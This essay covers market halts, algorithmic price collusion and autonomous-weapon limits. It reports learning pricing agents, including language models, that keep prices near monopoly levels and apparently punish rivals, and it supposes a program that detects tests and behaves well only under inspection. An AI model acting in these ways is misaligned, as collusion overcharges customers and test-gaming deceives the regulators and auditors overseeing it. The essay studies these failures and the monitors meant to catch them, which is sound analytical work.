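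### Whether halts calm a market

A halt gives people time to check whether a price reflects news or a faulty program, and gives buyers time to arrive. It also stops people who need to trade from doing so, and traders who expect a halt may try to close their positions before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the threshold that triggers the halt.

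For example, a fund that has to raise cash today could save 0.5 percent of the price by selling slowly, but it expects to lose 5 percent if trading halts before it finishes. When the chance of a halt is 4 percent, selling slowly has an expected loss of 0.2 percent, so the fund sells slowly. When the market falls closer to the threshold and the chance rises to 20 percent, the expected loss is 1 percent and the fund sells at once. Its sale pushes the price down and raises the chance of a halt for everyone else. A learning program could learn this strategy from past prices without being told about halts.

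The effect is hard to measure, because bad news alone can also push prices quickly towards a threshold. One example comes from China, which introduced market-wide halts in January 2016. A fall of 5 percent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the system. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would lock sellers in until the next day, so they had a strong reason to sell quickly.

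Evidence on price bands for single shares is mixed. Compared with the simpler halts of 2010, the bands led to fewer pauses in the largest US shares but more in the others. In early data, the bands did not appear to reduce the number of trades that exchanges later cancelled as clearly erroneous, although preventing such trades was one of their main purposes.

The American market-wide thresholds are farther apart than the Chinese ones were. On four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the S&P 500 fell by 7 percent and triggered a halt, but it did not reach the next threshold, 13 percent, on any of those days. The halts may have calmed the market, or the selling may have been running out anyway. Sellers also had less reason to rush, because the next halt was six percentage points away.

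## Pricing algorithms: when no single action breaks the rule

Online shops, petrol stations and landlords often let software set their prices. Software that learns from experience may learn to keep prices high, even though nobody programmed it to and it cannot communicate with its competitors. A market halt would not help, because rapid price changes trigger it, and these prices can stay too high without changing.

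The best-known evidence comes from simulations. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) had pairs of simple learning programs compete as sellers for hundreds of thousands of periods, each rewarded only for its own profit. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the other responded in a way that looked like punishment.

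### Two sellers and a table of 3,375 numbers

In the simulated market, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In every period both choose a price at the same moment, and customers buy from one of them or not at all. Seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 at the end of the formula stands for customers who buy nothing. The number 0.25 sets how readily customers switch to the cheaper product, and a smaller number would make them switch more readily.

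| Prices | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

When both sellers charge 1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing only its own price. This is a Nash equilibrium, and 1.47 is the competitive price in this market. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93. Two separate sellers would also earn more if both charged 1.93, but each could then earn even more in that period by undercutting the other.

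Each seller's program uses Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with a row for every situation, defined by the two prices from the previous period, and a column for every price it can charge. The program can choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with future profit discounted by 5 percent per period.

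After every period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the next situation)

If the old value was 6.00, the profit was 0.32 and the best value in the next row is 6.40, the new value is 6.06. Usually the program charges the price with the highest value in the current row, but sometimes it picks one at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price is 67 percent after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million. A session ends when, for both programs, the price with the highest value in each row has stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

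### Profits close to a monopoly's

Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by the profit gain

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is the average profit per seller at the end, πN the competitive profit and πM the monopoly profit. Δ is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. Over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, it averaged 0.85. In one common outcome, both programs charged about 1.78, which gives each a profit of 0.323 and a Δ of nearly 0.9. The result hardly depended on how fast the programs learned or explored, since Δ stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of these settings.

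Changes to the market weakened the effect without removing it. Δ fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It was 0.76 when one seller's costs were half the other's, and just under 0.6 when a competitor entered and left at random. Programs with no memory of past prices gained little. So did programs that gave later profit much less weight, with a Δ of 0.16 when each period's profit counted for 35 percent as much as the previous period's. This fits the standard theory of cartels, in which sellers keep prices high because they remember who undercut them and care about future profit.

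### The forced price cut

According to that theory, undercutting must cost more later than it brings in now. In the table above, seller 1 gains about 0.07 by cutting its price from 1.93 to 1.66. If both sellers then charge the competitive price for one period before returning to 1.93, seller 1 loses about 0.11, so even a short punishment would deter the cut.

To see whether the programs had learned something like this, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second program dropped to about 1.54. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lowered the first program's total profit. This matters because economists usually reserve the word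 "collusion" for high prices that sellers defend by punishing each other.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that reading. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, froze the policies and found the same drop and return in prices. But when they forced the first program to *raise* its price, which gave the second nothing to punish, the second responded in much the same way. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices, so those programs would have returned to them after any disturbance.

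They also calculated the most profitable long-run plan against each frozen program, which earned on average 17.5 percent more than the program's partner did. Undercutting once and then returning to the old policy was unprofitable, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a better plan of deviations was profitable. On this account, prices stay high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found that plan. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs of programs until they had settled by the original criterion, the missed profit fell to 10.4 percent, which is still substantial.

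Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both programs went below the forced price before raising their prices again, which they think a merely mechanical return would not produce. The newer tests seem more telling because they examine what the programs do in all situations and against other opponents. But these tests do not overturn the finding that prices were high, and customers pay those prices whether or not the programs punish each other for price cuts.

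### Slow learning and simple programs

A pair of pricing algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle with settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that German petrol prices change about once an hour. At that rate, 850,000 periods would take 97 years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. The benefit of such training is limited because the programs learn to coordinate with a particular partner. When the researchers matched trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. As the programs kept learning, they brought Δ back up and settled in less than a tenth of the original time.

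A later paper, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, describes more advanced programs that learn to collude much faster in some runs. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) cites experiments in which Q-learning programs and language models reached high prices far sooner when they started from pretrained policies.

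The design of the programs also matters. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measure prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). With the same amount of training, their pairs scored 0.64 when they could choose among 15 prices but only 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues still found a Δ of 0.7 with 100 prices, but they let their programs train until they settled. In a study by Asker and colleagues, short-sighted programs that also worked out what every other price would have earned ended up at the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. But *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also reports prices above the competitive level from two methods that use neural networks rather than Q-learning tables.

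A statistical error can have the same result. If both sellers in the simulated market raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.78 at about the same time, each loses 12 percent of its sales, whereas a seller that raised its price alone would lose about 56 percent. A program that ignores its competitor's price will therefore underestimate how much a price increase reduces sales, and will raise its price further. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines this kind of error, including in a model fitted to the US rental market.

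### Language models and real markets

A seller can now hand its pricing to a large language model, which needs only instructions in ordinary language. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that this renewed the concern because firms would be put off by earlier programs, which needed long training and which competitors might exploit. Fish and colleagues tested language-model agents in a similar market, and these also reached prices above the competitive level. Real sellers use different models, instructions and data, which might make coordination harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes experiments that vary these differences one at a time, with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

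Field evidence comes mainly from German petrol stations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Assad and colleagues found pricing software raised margins only where a station had a local competitor. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without a competitor should have gained too, so weaker competition is the likelier explanation. But firms rarely disclose how their software works, and nobody has shown that these programs learned anything like the strategies in the simulations. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes the size of the threat from self-learning programs as still disputed.

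### Nothing for a filter to block

Suppose a regulator put a safety filter on each seller's program in the simulated market, and one program proposed a price of 1.78. The filter would have no good reason to refuse it. That would be the competitive price if each unit cost 1.35 to make instead of 1. A careful seller might also try it for a week to see how customers react.

A filter that checked both prices would have the same difficulty, because two competing sellers with high costs would also both charge 1.78. The outcome is objectionable because of how the sellers' prices depend on each other over time, and how they compare with what each seller would charge if it took the other's price as given. No list of forbidden prices can capture this collective property.

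A central shield, which worked for small groups of simulated robots, would have to approve every combination of prices before sellers could charge them. Whoever ran it would be setting prices for the whole market, roughly as a cartel does. If the state ran it, this would be price control.

US antitrust law has a similar gap, because programs that coordinate without communicating usually don't break it. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that US courts generally require an express agreement between competitors before they find a breach of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by watching each other, as "not in itself unlawful". One reason is that courts can't think of a workable order against it. Stephen Breyer argued in 1988, before he joined the Supreme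 Court, that a judge can hardly tell a firm to ignore how its competitors will probably react.

### Price caps

A filter could enforce a price cap, because a cap forbids particular prices. If the cap in the simulated market were 1.50, the programs could not keep prices far above 1.47, however well they coordinated.

The regulator would have to know costs and demand to set the cap, and update it whenever either changed. If the cost of a unit rose from 1 to 1.2, the competitive price would rise to about 1.65. A cap of 1.50 would then cut the sellers' margin by a third, and some might leave the market. A cautious regulator might set the cap at 1.65 from the start, but while costs stayed at 1, sellers who both charged 1.65 would capture almost 60 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would earn. A published cap might also help sellers coordinate by giving every program the same obvious price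 to settle on.

Like Citigroup's limit on baskets, a cap would catch extreme cases but miss moderate ones. It may work in a market with one standard product and well-known costs, but an online shop with a million products would need a separate cap for each one.

### Bans on shared data and common software

Regulators have had more success where competitors use the same software. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that its software used landlords' confidential data to help them align their rents, and that the company pushed landlords to accept its recommendations automatically. RealPage denied breaking the law.

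The DOJ and RealPage announced a settlement on 24 November 2025, in which RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing (Williams, 2025, *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage*). The software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to set rents. RealPage must also stop training its models on active leases, must not model areas smaller than a state, and must remove or redesign features that limit price decreases (Real Estate News, 2025). Certain training data must be at least a year old, landlords must turn on automatic acceptance themselves, and a court monitor checks compliance (CRE Daily, *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*). A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement by 19 May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

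These terms restrict what goes into the program without forbidding any particular rent. Checking the inputs is much easier than checking whether a rent is too high. A program that never receives a competitor's confidential data cannot learn to use it, so this part of the settlement works as a hard constraint as long as the monitor can see all the inputs.

WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina is still pursuing its own case. In a separate lawsuit by renters, 41 landlords and property managers agreed to pay $359.9 million without admitting liability, and a Tennessee court gave final approval on 15 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* adds that the formula for dividing the money assumes overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market, and that claims against RealPage continue.

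Several states have written similar limits into law:

- **California.** Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers all industries. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, explains that it applies to any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Using or distributing such a "common pricing algorithm" is illegal as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Coercing someone to adopt its recommended price is illegal too.
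- **New York.** The state's 2025 law applies only to rental housing. JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* describes it as an outright ban on landlords' use of such programs. It also forbids outside companies to run software that performs a "coordinating function" for separate landlords.
- **Connecticut.** The ban concerns rent-setting software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), penalties reach $100,000 for a person and $1 million for a company.

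Washington also restricts rent-setting software, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*, and cities including Seattle, Philadelphia and San Francisco have their own bans. The law firm Davis Polk explains that courts applying older antitrust law disagree about shared pricing software. Some hold it unlawful in itself, while others weigh its effects on competition case by case.

None of these rules would have changed the outcome of the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. Each program belonged to one seller and used only that seller's profits and both sellers' public prices. A regulator who wanted to take away even that information would have to hide prices from competitors, which would also make them hard for customers to compare.

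### Testing a seller's program

Regulators could instead examine each program before or during use. They might read its code, but Hartline and colleagues point out that a neural network's code reveals little about what the network will do. They might run the program on artificial data, but real markets produce far more situations than anyone can test. A program could also detect a test and behave well only then, as Volkswagen's diesel software did during emissions checks.

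A more basic problem is that a program's prices can depend on which program it is paired with. In experiments by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, trained programs scored 0.67 on their price scale with their own partners. They averaged 0.155 against nine simple opponents that the researchers had written, and scored 0.134 with partners from other training runs. An inspector who tested each program separately against a standard opponent would have found nearly competitive prices and approved programs that overcharged customers when paired with their usual partners.

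This result also suggests separating the partners as a remedy, for example by bringing in a new competitor. Frozen programs would then lose most of their ability to keep prices high, but programs that keep learning could rebuild it, as the rematched pairs in the original experiment did.

### The regret audit

Hartline and colleagues propose to check the prices that a seller actually charged. Their audit asks whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, while its competitors' prices stayed as they were. If pₜ is the price in period t, uₜ(p) the profit that a price p would have earned in that period, and σ a rule that replaces each price with some other price, the *calibrated regret* is

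max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

where T is the number of periods. A seller that responds well to its market has little regret, and its regret approaches zero as it learns.

Suppose both sellers in the simulated market charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each in every period. With the rival's price fixed at 1.78, seller 1 could have earned 0.355 by charging 1.61. Its regret therefore stays at about 0.03 per period, and it fails the audit. The regret calculation leaves out any price cut the rival might have made in response, because the audit is meant to detect sellers that keep their prices high for fear of retaliation.

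A weaker measure, *external regret*, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show with an example why this is not enough. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and can tell which buyers place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as seller 2. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, and no single price would have earned more than about 0.177, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 instead of 0.66. Calibrated regret detects the problem because it is calculated separately for each price. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that in a two-seller market like the simulated one, programs without external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices.

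To calculate regret, the auditor has to know what a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. To make this possible, the program chooses its prices partly at random and records the probabilities. If it charges 1.61 in one period out of 20, chosen at random, the auditor can multiply the sales in those periods by 20 to estimate the sales at 1.61 over all periods. The first version of the audit required every possible price to have some chance of being charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. For prices the seller never tried, its test assumes the least favourable result that fits the data.

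The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs either, so a seller passes if its prices make sense for *some* cost in a plausible range. This is the audit's main weakness. The sellers who charge 1.78 would have no regret if their cost were 1.35, so they pass if the range includes 1.35. If the auditor can establish that the cost is at most 1.1, their regret is still about 0.017 per period and they fail. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same pattern with Q-learning programs. Their test detected high prices with a narrow range of costs and missed them when the range was too wide. A regulator therefore has to investigate costs, as it would to set a price cap, but here it only needs an upper limit.

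### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that a regulator could not prevent high prices just by forbidding programs that punish. In their model, the first seller uses any program whose external regret approaches zero, and the second seller chooses a pricing policy that earns it a good profit against that program. Prices end up within a constant factor of the monopoly price, even if the second seller's policy never reacts to the first seller's prices and so cannot contain a threat.

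For example, suppose two sellers have no production costs, and all customers buy from the cheaper one and pay at most 1. Sellers set prices in steps of 0.01, so competition would push prices down to 0.01 or 0.02. In every period, the second seller tosses a coin and charges either 1.00 or 0.49. The first seller's program learns to charge 0.99, which wins half the time and earns 0.495 on average, because charging 0.48 would win every customer but earn only 0.48. The second seller wins whenever it charges 0.49 and earns 0.245 on average. Customers pay 0.74 on average, and both sellers earn far more than they would in competition.

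The first seller's program passes any test of regret, because 0.99 is the best reply to a coin toss. The second seller reacts to nothing, so a ban on threats would not affect it. But it would fail the audit of Hartline and colleagues, since charging 0.98 instead of 1.00 would have won it the customers it lost. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that the two programs can be chosen so that neither seller would gain by switching to another.

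The audit therefore has to cover both sellers. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) confirms that prices fall when both have low calibrated regret, but may not when only one does. The audit is unusual among limits on individual agents because each seller can pass it whatever the others do, and the market becomes competitive if they all pass. But the audit relies on evidence that builds up over many periods, so it does not block a price in advance, and customers pay the high prices in the meantime.

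Chassang and Ortner's proposal comes closer to a safety filter. They would require sellers to attach a monitor, called a pricing wrapper, to their pricing programs so that the program and monitor together keep regret low. Like a collision filter, the wrapper would sit outside the learned policy, but it would limit a pattern of prices over time rather than any one price. The requirement would have to cover every seller in the market. If it exempted small firms, for example, one of them could act as the seller who tosses a coin.

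## Autonomous weapons: limits on target, area, time and learning

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. In war, a single attack on a civilian can be unlawful, so a rule can forbid it, whereas a seller can keep prices too high without any single price looking wrong. But the weapon can follow the rule only if it recognises the civilian.

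Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the convention's protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and that not all autonomous weapons use AI. A mine also explodes without anyone approving it, and one of the protocols sets numerical limits on how long certain mines may keep working.

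### Mines that must switch themselves off

Amended Protocol II, which the CCW's members adopted in 1996, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Nobody can fence off every place where these mines may land or easily collect them after a battle, so each mine must have two mechanisms. The first blows up the mine and must work within 30 days in at least 90 percent of cases. The second is a backup that disables the mine, for example when a battery it needs runs out. Together they must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

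If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain unexploded after 30 days and up to ten may still work after 120. If all 1,000 remain, the backup can fail in only 1% of them. If the mines fail independently at the permitted rate, the chance that all 10,000 are harmless by day 120 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000, so people who return to their fields must expect some live mines. Deminers cannot tell the ten live mines from the 990 with flat batteries, so they have to treat all 1,000 as live.

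The two figures also allow all 10,000 mines to work during the first 30 days. The time limit shortens the danger, but while a mine works, either a soldier or a child can set it off. Many governments considered the limit too weak, and the Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines outright for its members.

The limit still has two advantages as a hard constraint. A flat battery stops the mine whatever its electronics do, and a buyer can test whether mines stop working on time. If 3,000 mines from a production line all stop working within 120 days, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 from that line would still work after that time.

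### The draft rules of December 2025

From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) worked on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft dated 18 December, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. It prohibits using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.

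The draft also calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, and lists measures by which states should ensure it. Several of them would limit the weapon itself:

| Limit in the draft | What the weapon needs to keep it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A clock | The situation on the ground changes before time runs out |
| Area | Its own position | Someone jams or falsifies satellite signals |
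| Number of engagements | A count of attacks | Drones in a swarm lose contact and cannot share the count |
| Types of target | Software that recognises them | The software mistakes one object for another |
| No significant changes to mission parameters by the system itself | Parameters that learning cannot reach | Many small changes add up |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | A radio link or a timer | The link or the mechanism fails |

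Unlike the mine protocol, the draft sets no numerical limits and leaves each state to set its own for duration, distance and number. It also words these measures only as things states "should" do.

The deactivation clause lets a state choose between a way to switch the weapon off in time and a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself. An off switch is control in use and needs a working link to an operator, while a timer works without one. The clause sets no maximum failure rate for either option. If governments adopted the mine protocol's limit of one failure in 1,000, a swarm of 500 drones failing independently at that rate would still have a 39 percent chance of leaving at least one active.

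Under the learning clause, the system must not be able to "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Suppose a weapon widens its search radius by 1 percent whenever it finds no target. No single step looks significant, but after 70 steps the radius has doubled and the weapon searches four times the area. Designers could prevent this by storing a maximum radius where the learning process cannot change it.

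Learning can also change what a weapon attacks while every mission parameter stays the same. The stored target type may remain "military truck" while the weapon keeps updating its classifier, the learned program that decides which objects count as military trucks. If the classifier gradually counts more delivery vans as military trucks, the weapon will attack them. Freezing only the mission parameters would therefore leave the most important learned component free to change. Another part of the draft asks states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets, but officials cannot review an update that the weapon makes mid-flight.

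### What survived in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report keeps a description of autonomous weapons, the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with it. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening other provisions. The final version drops ethical considerations and all references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

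The learning clause seems to have disappeared in the last hours. In a United Nations transcript from the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye says it understands that paragraph 36(d) would still allow a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human had authorised, so the draft apparently still had a clause on such parameters. The following week, governments met to prepare the CCW's review conference. In the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France lists among the missing elements legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters. The United States says the group ran out of time to agree when and how states should review modifications. The consensus text thus appears to lack both of the December draft's main safeguards against a weapon that changes after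 approval.

Neither France nor Human Rights Watch lists the limits on target types, duration, area and number among the losses. Brazil says the report contains a baseline of measures for human control, so these limits may have survived in some form. But Brazil also regrets that the report does not recognise the ban on weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate or limit. That ban was the general rule behind the specific limits, and it would have applied even where a state set no numerical limits.

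Two other provisions were dropped before the final day. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships (ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)). On 3 September, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed a paragraph that covered manufacture, among other matters. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript).

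### Two more years of talks

The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. Its members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

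The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the United States wanted a mandate of five years instead of two (HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*). Russia had argued in September that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. China supported developing rules and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology.

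Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Human Rights Watch, citing the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, put the number of CCW members supporting negotiations by September at 70. Germany was willing to join negotiations on a binding protocol but did not rule out a weaker mandate.

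Singapore argued in September that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that develop these weapons, which is the main argument for patience. The ICRC (2026) answers this kind of worry by pointing out that treaties have restricted biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines. However, the United States, Russia and China have stayed outside the Ottawa Convention on landmines. Both sides have a point, because a treaty can make a weapon less common and less respectable without binding the largest armies.

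The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each strike. A weapon must complete its attack within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

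The directive's limits on time and area resemble those in the December draft, so at least on these limits, the United States seems to object to a treaty more because of who could change it than because of what it would require. The department can rewrite or waive its own directive, but it could not rewrite a treaty alone.

### Limits on place, time and number

A weapon can measure its position, the time and the number of its attacks, so a simple safety filter can enforce limits on all three without interpreting camera images. The weapon's position estimate can be wrong, as with any geofence, but engineers can estimate the error and add a margin.

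The number of attacks a swarm makes depends on all its drones together. Suppose a commander allows 100 drones, each carrying one warhead, to make ten attacks in total. With a working radio network, the drones can keep a common count. If the enemy jams the network, each drone's own copy of the count may stay below ten, and the swarm could make up to 100 attacks.

The commander can avoid this by dividing the allowance before launch. Ten drones receive permission to attack, and the other 90 only search. The total then cannot exceed ten, even without communication. But the swarm loses permissions when it loses the drones that hold them. If the enemy shoots down 30 drones at random, on average seven of the ten permissions are left, and the surviving drones cannot reassign the lost ones without a link.

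This works because the limit is a simple sum. The law of war also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This rule of proportionality is harder to divide among drones. Suppose a town has two bridges, and two drones each have permission to destroy a different one. Either attack may be acceptable while the other bridge stands, but together they would cut the town off from its hospital. Separate limits on the drones would not prevent this unless the designers had foreseen the combination.

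The weapon also needs a fallback action for when its time runs out. A drone that holds its fire is usually safer for civilians than one that attacks, but it still carries explosives. It may have to fly home, land or destroy itself, and the safest choice depends on what is below it. The December draft mentions self-destruction but not where it should happen. A ship's crew could die if its defensive weapons hold their fire during a missile attack, so designers of such weapons may choose a different fallback.

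### The ethical governor

Some rules, such as the duty to spare civilians, the wounded and soldiers who surrender, require the weapon to recognise a person's status or intentions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the first full proposal for enforcing such rules by machine in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). His "ethical governor" is a safety filter between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks. Its rules come from the law of war and the orders for the mission.

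The governor works with two kinds of constraint. A forbidding constraint rules an attack out, for example because the target is a protected building. An obligating constraint calls for an attack under stated conditions. For a proposed attack a, the rule is

permit(a) = (no forbidding constraint rules out a) ∧ (some obligating constraint calls for a)

The system therefore holds its fire unless there is a positive reason to attack and no reason against it. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and an aiming point that reduce it. If every option would do too much harm relative to the target's importance, the governor refuses permission to fire. An operator can override a refusal after accepting responsibility for doing so, so the limit is a hard constraint on the policy but not on the people in charge.

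In one simulation, a drone found a group of enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked an attack because the rules protected such places. Arkin modelled the case on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces did not fire on a gathering of Taliban at a funeral. The simulation shows that the logic can prevent an attack on a lawful target in a protected place. It provides little evidence that the system can recognise fighters, because the simulator had already identified them. The cemetery was marked on a map, so even a simple geofence could have protected it.

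To judge proportionality, the governor must compare civilian harm with military advantage, so it also needs a number for the importance of each target, which no camera can supply. A bridge may be vital while an army retreats across it and worthless an hour later. If a commander enters the number before launch, the comparison is correct only while the commander's plan stays the same.

Arkin also argued that a robot might behave better than a soldier, because it does not have to shoot first to protect itself and feels neither fear nor anger. Russia similarly said in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce the harm from the use of force. The ICRC answers that the most technologically advanced recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reason to distrust promises about precise weapons in general, but it does not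 test Arkin's claim, which is about a weapon that obeys limits few armies have tried to build.

### A rule is only as reliable as the classifier

A perfectly enforced rule can still fail if it depends on a learned classifier. Suppose a weapon's fixed rule is to attack only objects classified as military trucks. The classifier recognises 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. The result then depends heavily on where the weapon searches:

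| Place | Military trucks | Civilian trucks | Correctly identified | Civilian trucks misidentified | Civilian share of identified targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| Closed road near the front | 10 | 20 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |

In the town, the weapon follows the rule in every attack because it never fires at anything it has classified as civilian, but about half of the trucks it identifies as targets are civilian. A limit of five attacks would reduce the expected number of civilian trucks hit from ten to about 2.6 but would not change that proportion. A geofence that kept the weapon on the closed road would do much more to protect civilians. The limits that a machine can check are therefore also the best protection against errors in the limits it cannot check.

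A swarm can make these errors more frequent. If ten drones each look at all the trucks in the town, any of them can attack, and their mistakes are independent, then each civilian truck has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent, chance of being misidentified by at least one drone. About 96 civilian trucks would then be misidentified instead of ten. Requiring two drones to agree before an attack would help greatly if their mistakes were independent, since a given pair would both misidentify the same truck only once in 10,000 times. But two copies of the same classifier will often make the same mistake. If every copy would misidentify five of the ten trucks because of an unusual shape or paint, those five remain in danger however many drones have to agree.

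Governments could try to set a maximum failure rate, as they did for mines. Suppose a treaty allowed no more than one civilian truck among every 1,000 trucks identified as targets. To comply in the town, the classifier could misidentify only about one in 105,000 civilian trucks. On the closed road, it could misidentify one in 2,100. A mine's battery runs flat in much the same way in both places, but a classifier that misidentified one in 2,100 civilian trucks would meet the standard on the road and fail it badly in the town. A maximum failure rate would therefore mean little without a limit on where users can send the weapon.

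To show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier meets the town's standard, a tester would have to run it on about 315,000 different civilian trucks without one error. The trucks would also have to be like those in the next war, in the same weather and perhaps with the same damage. An enemy would try to make military trucks look civilian.

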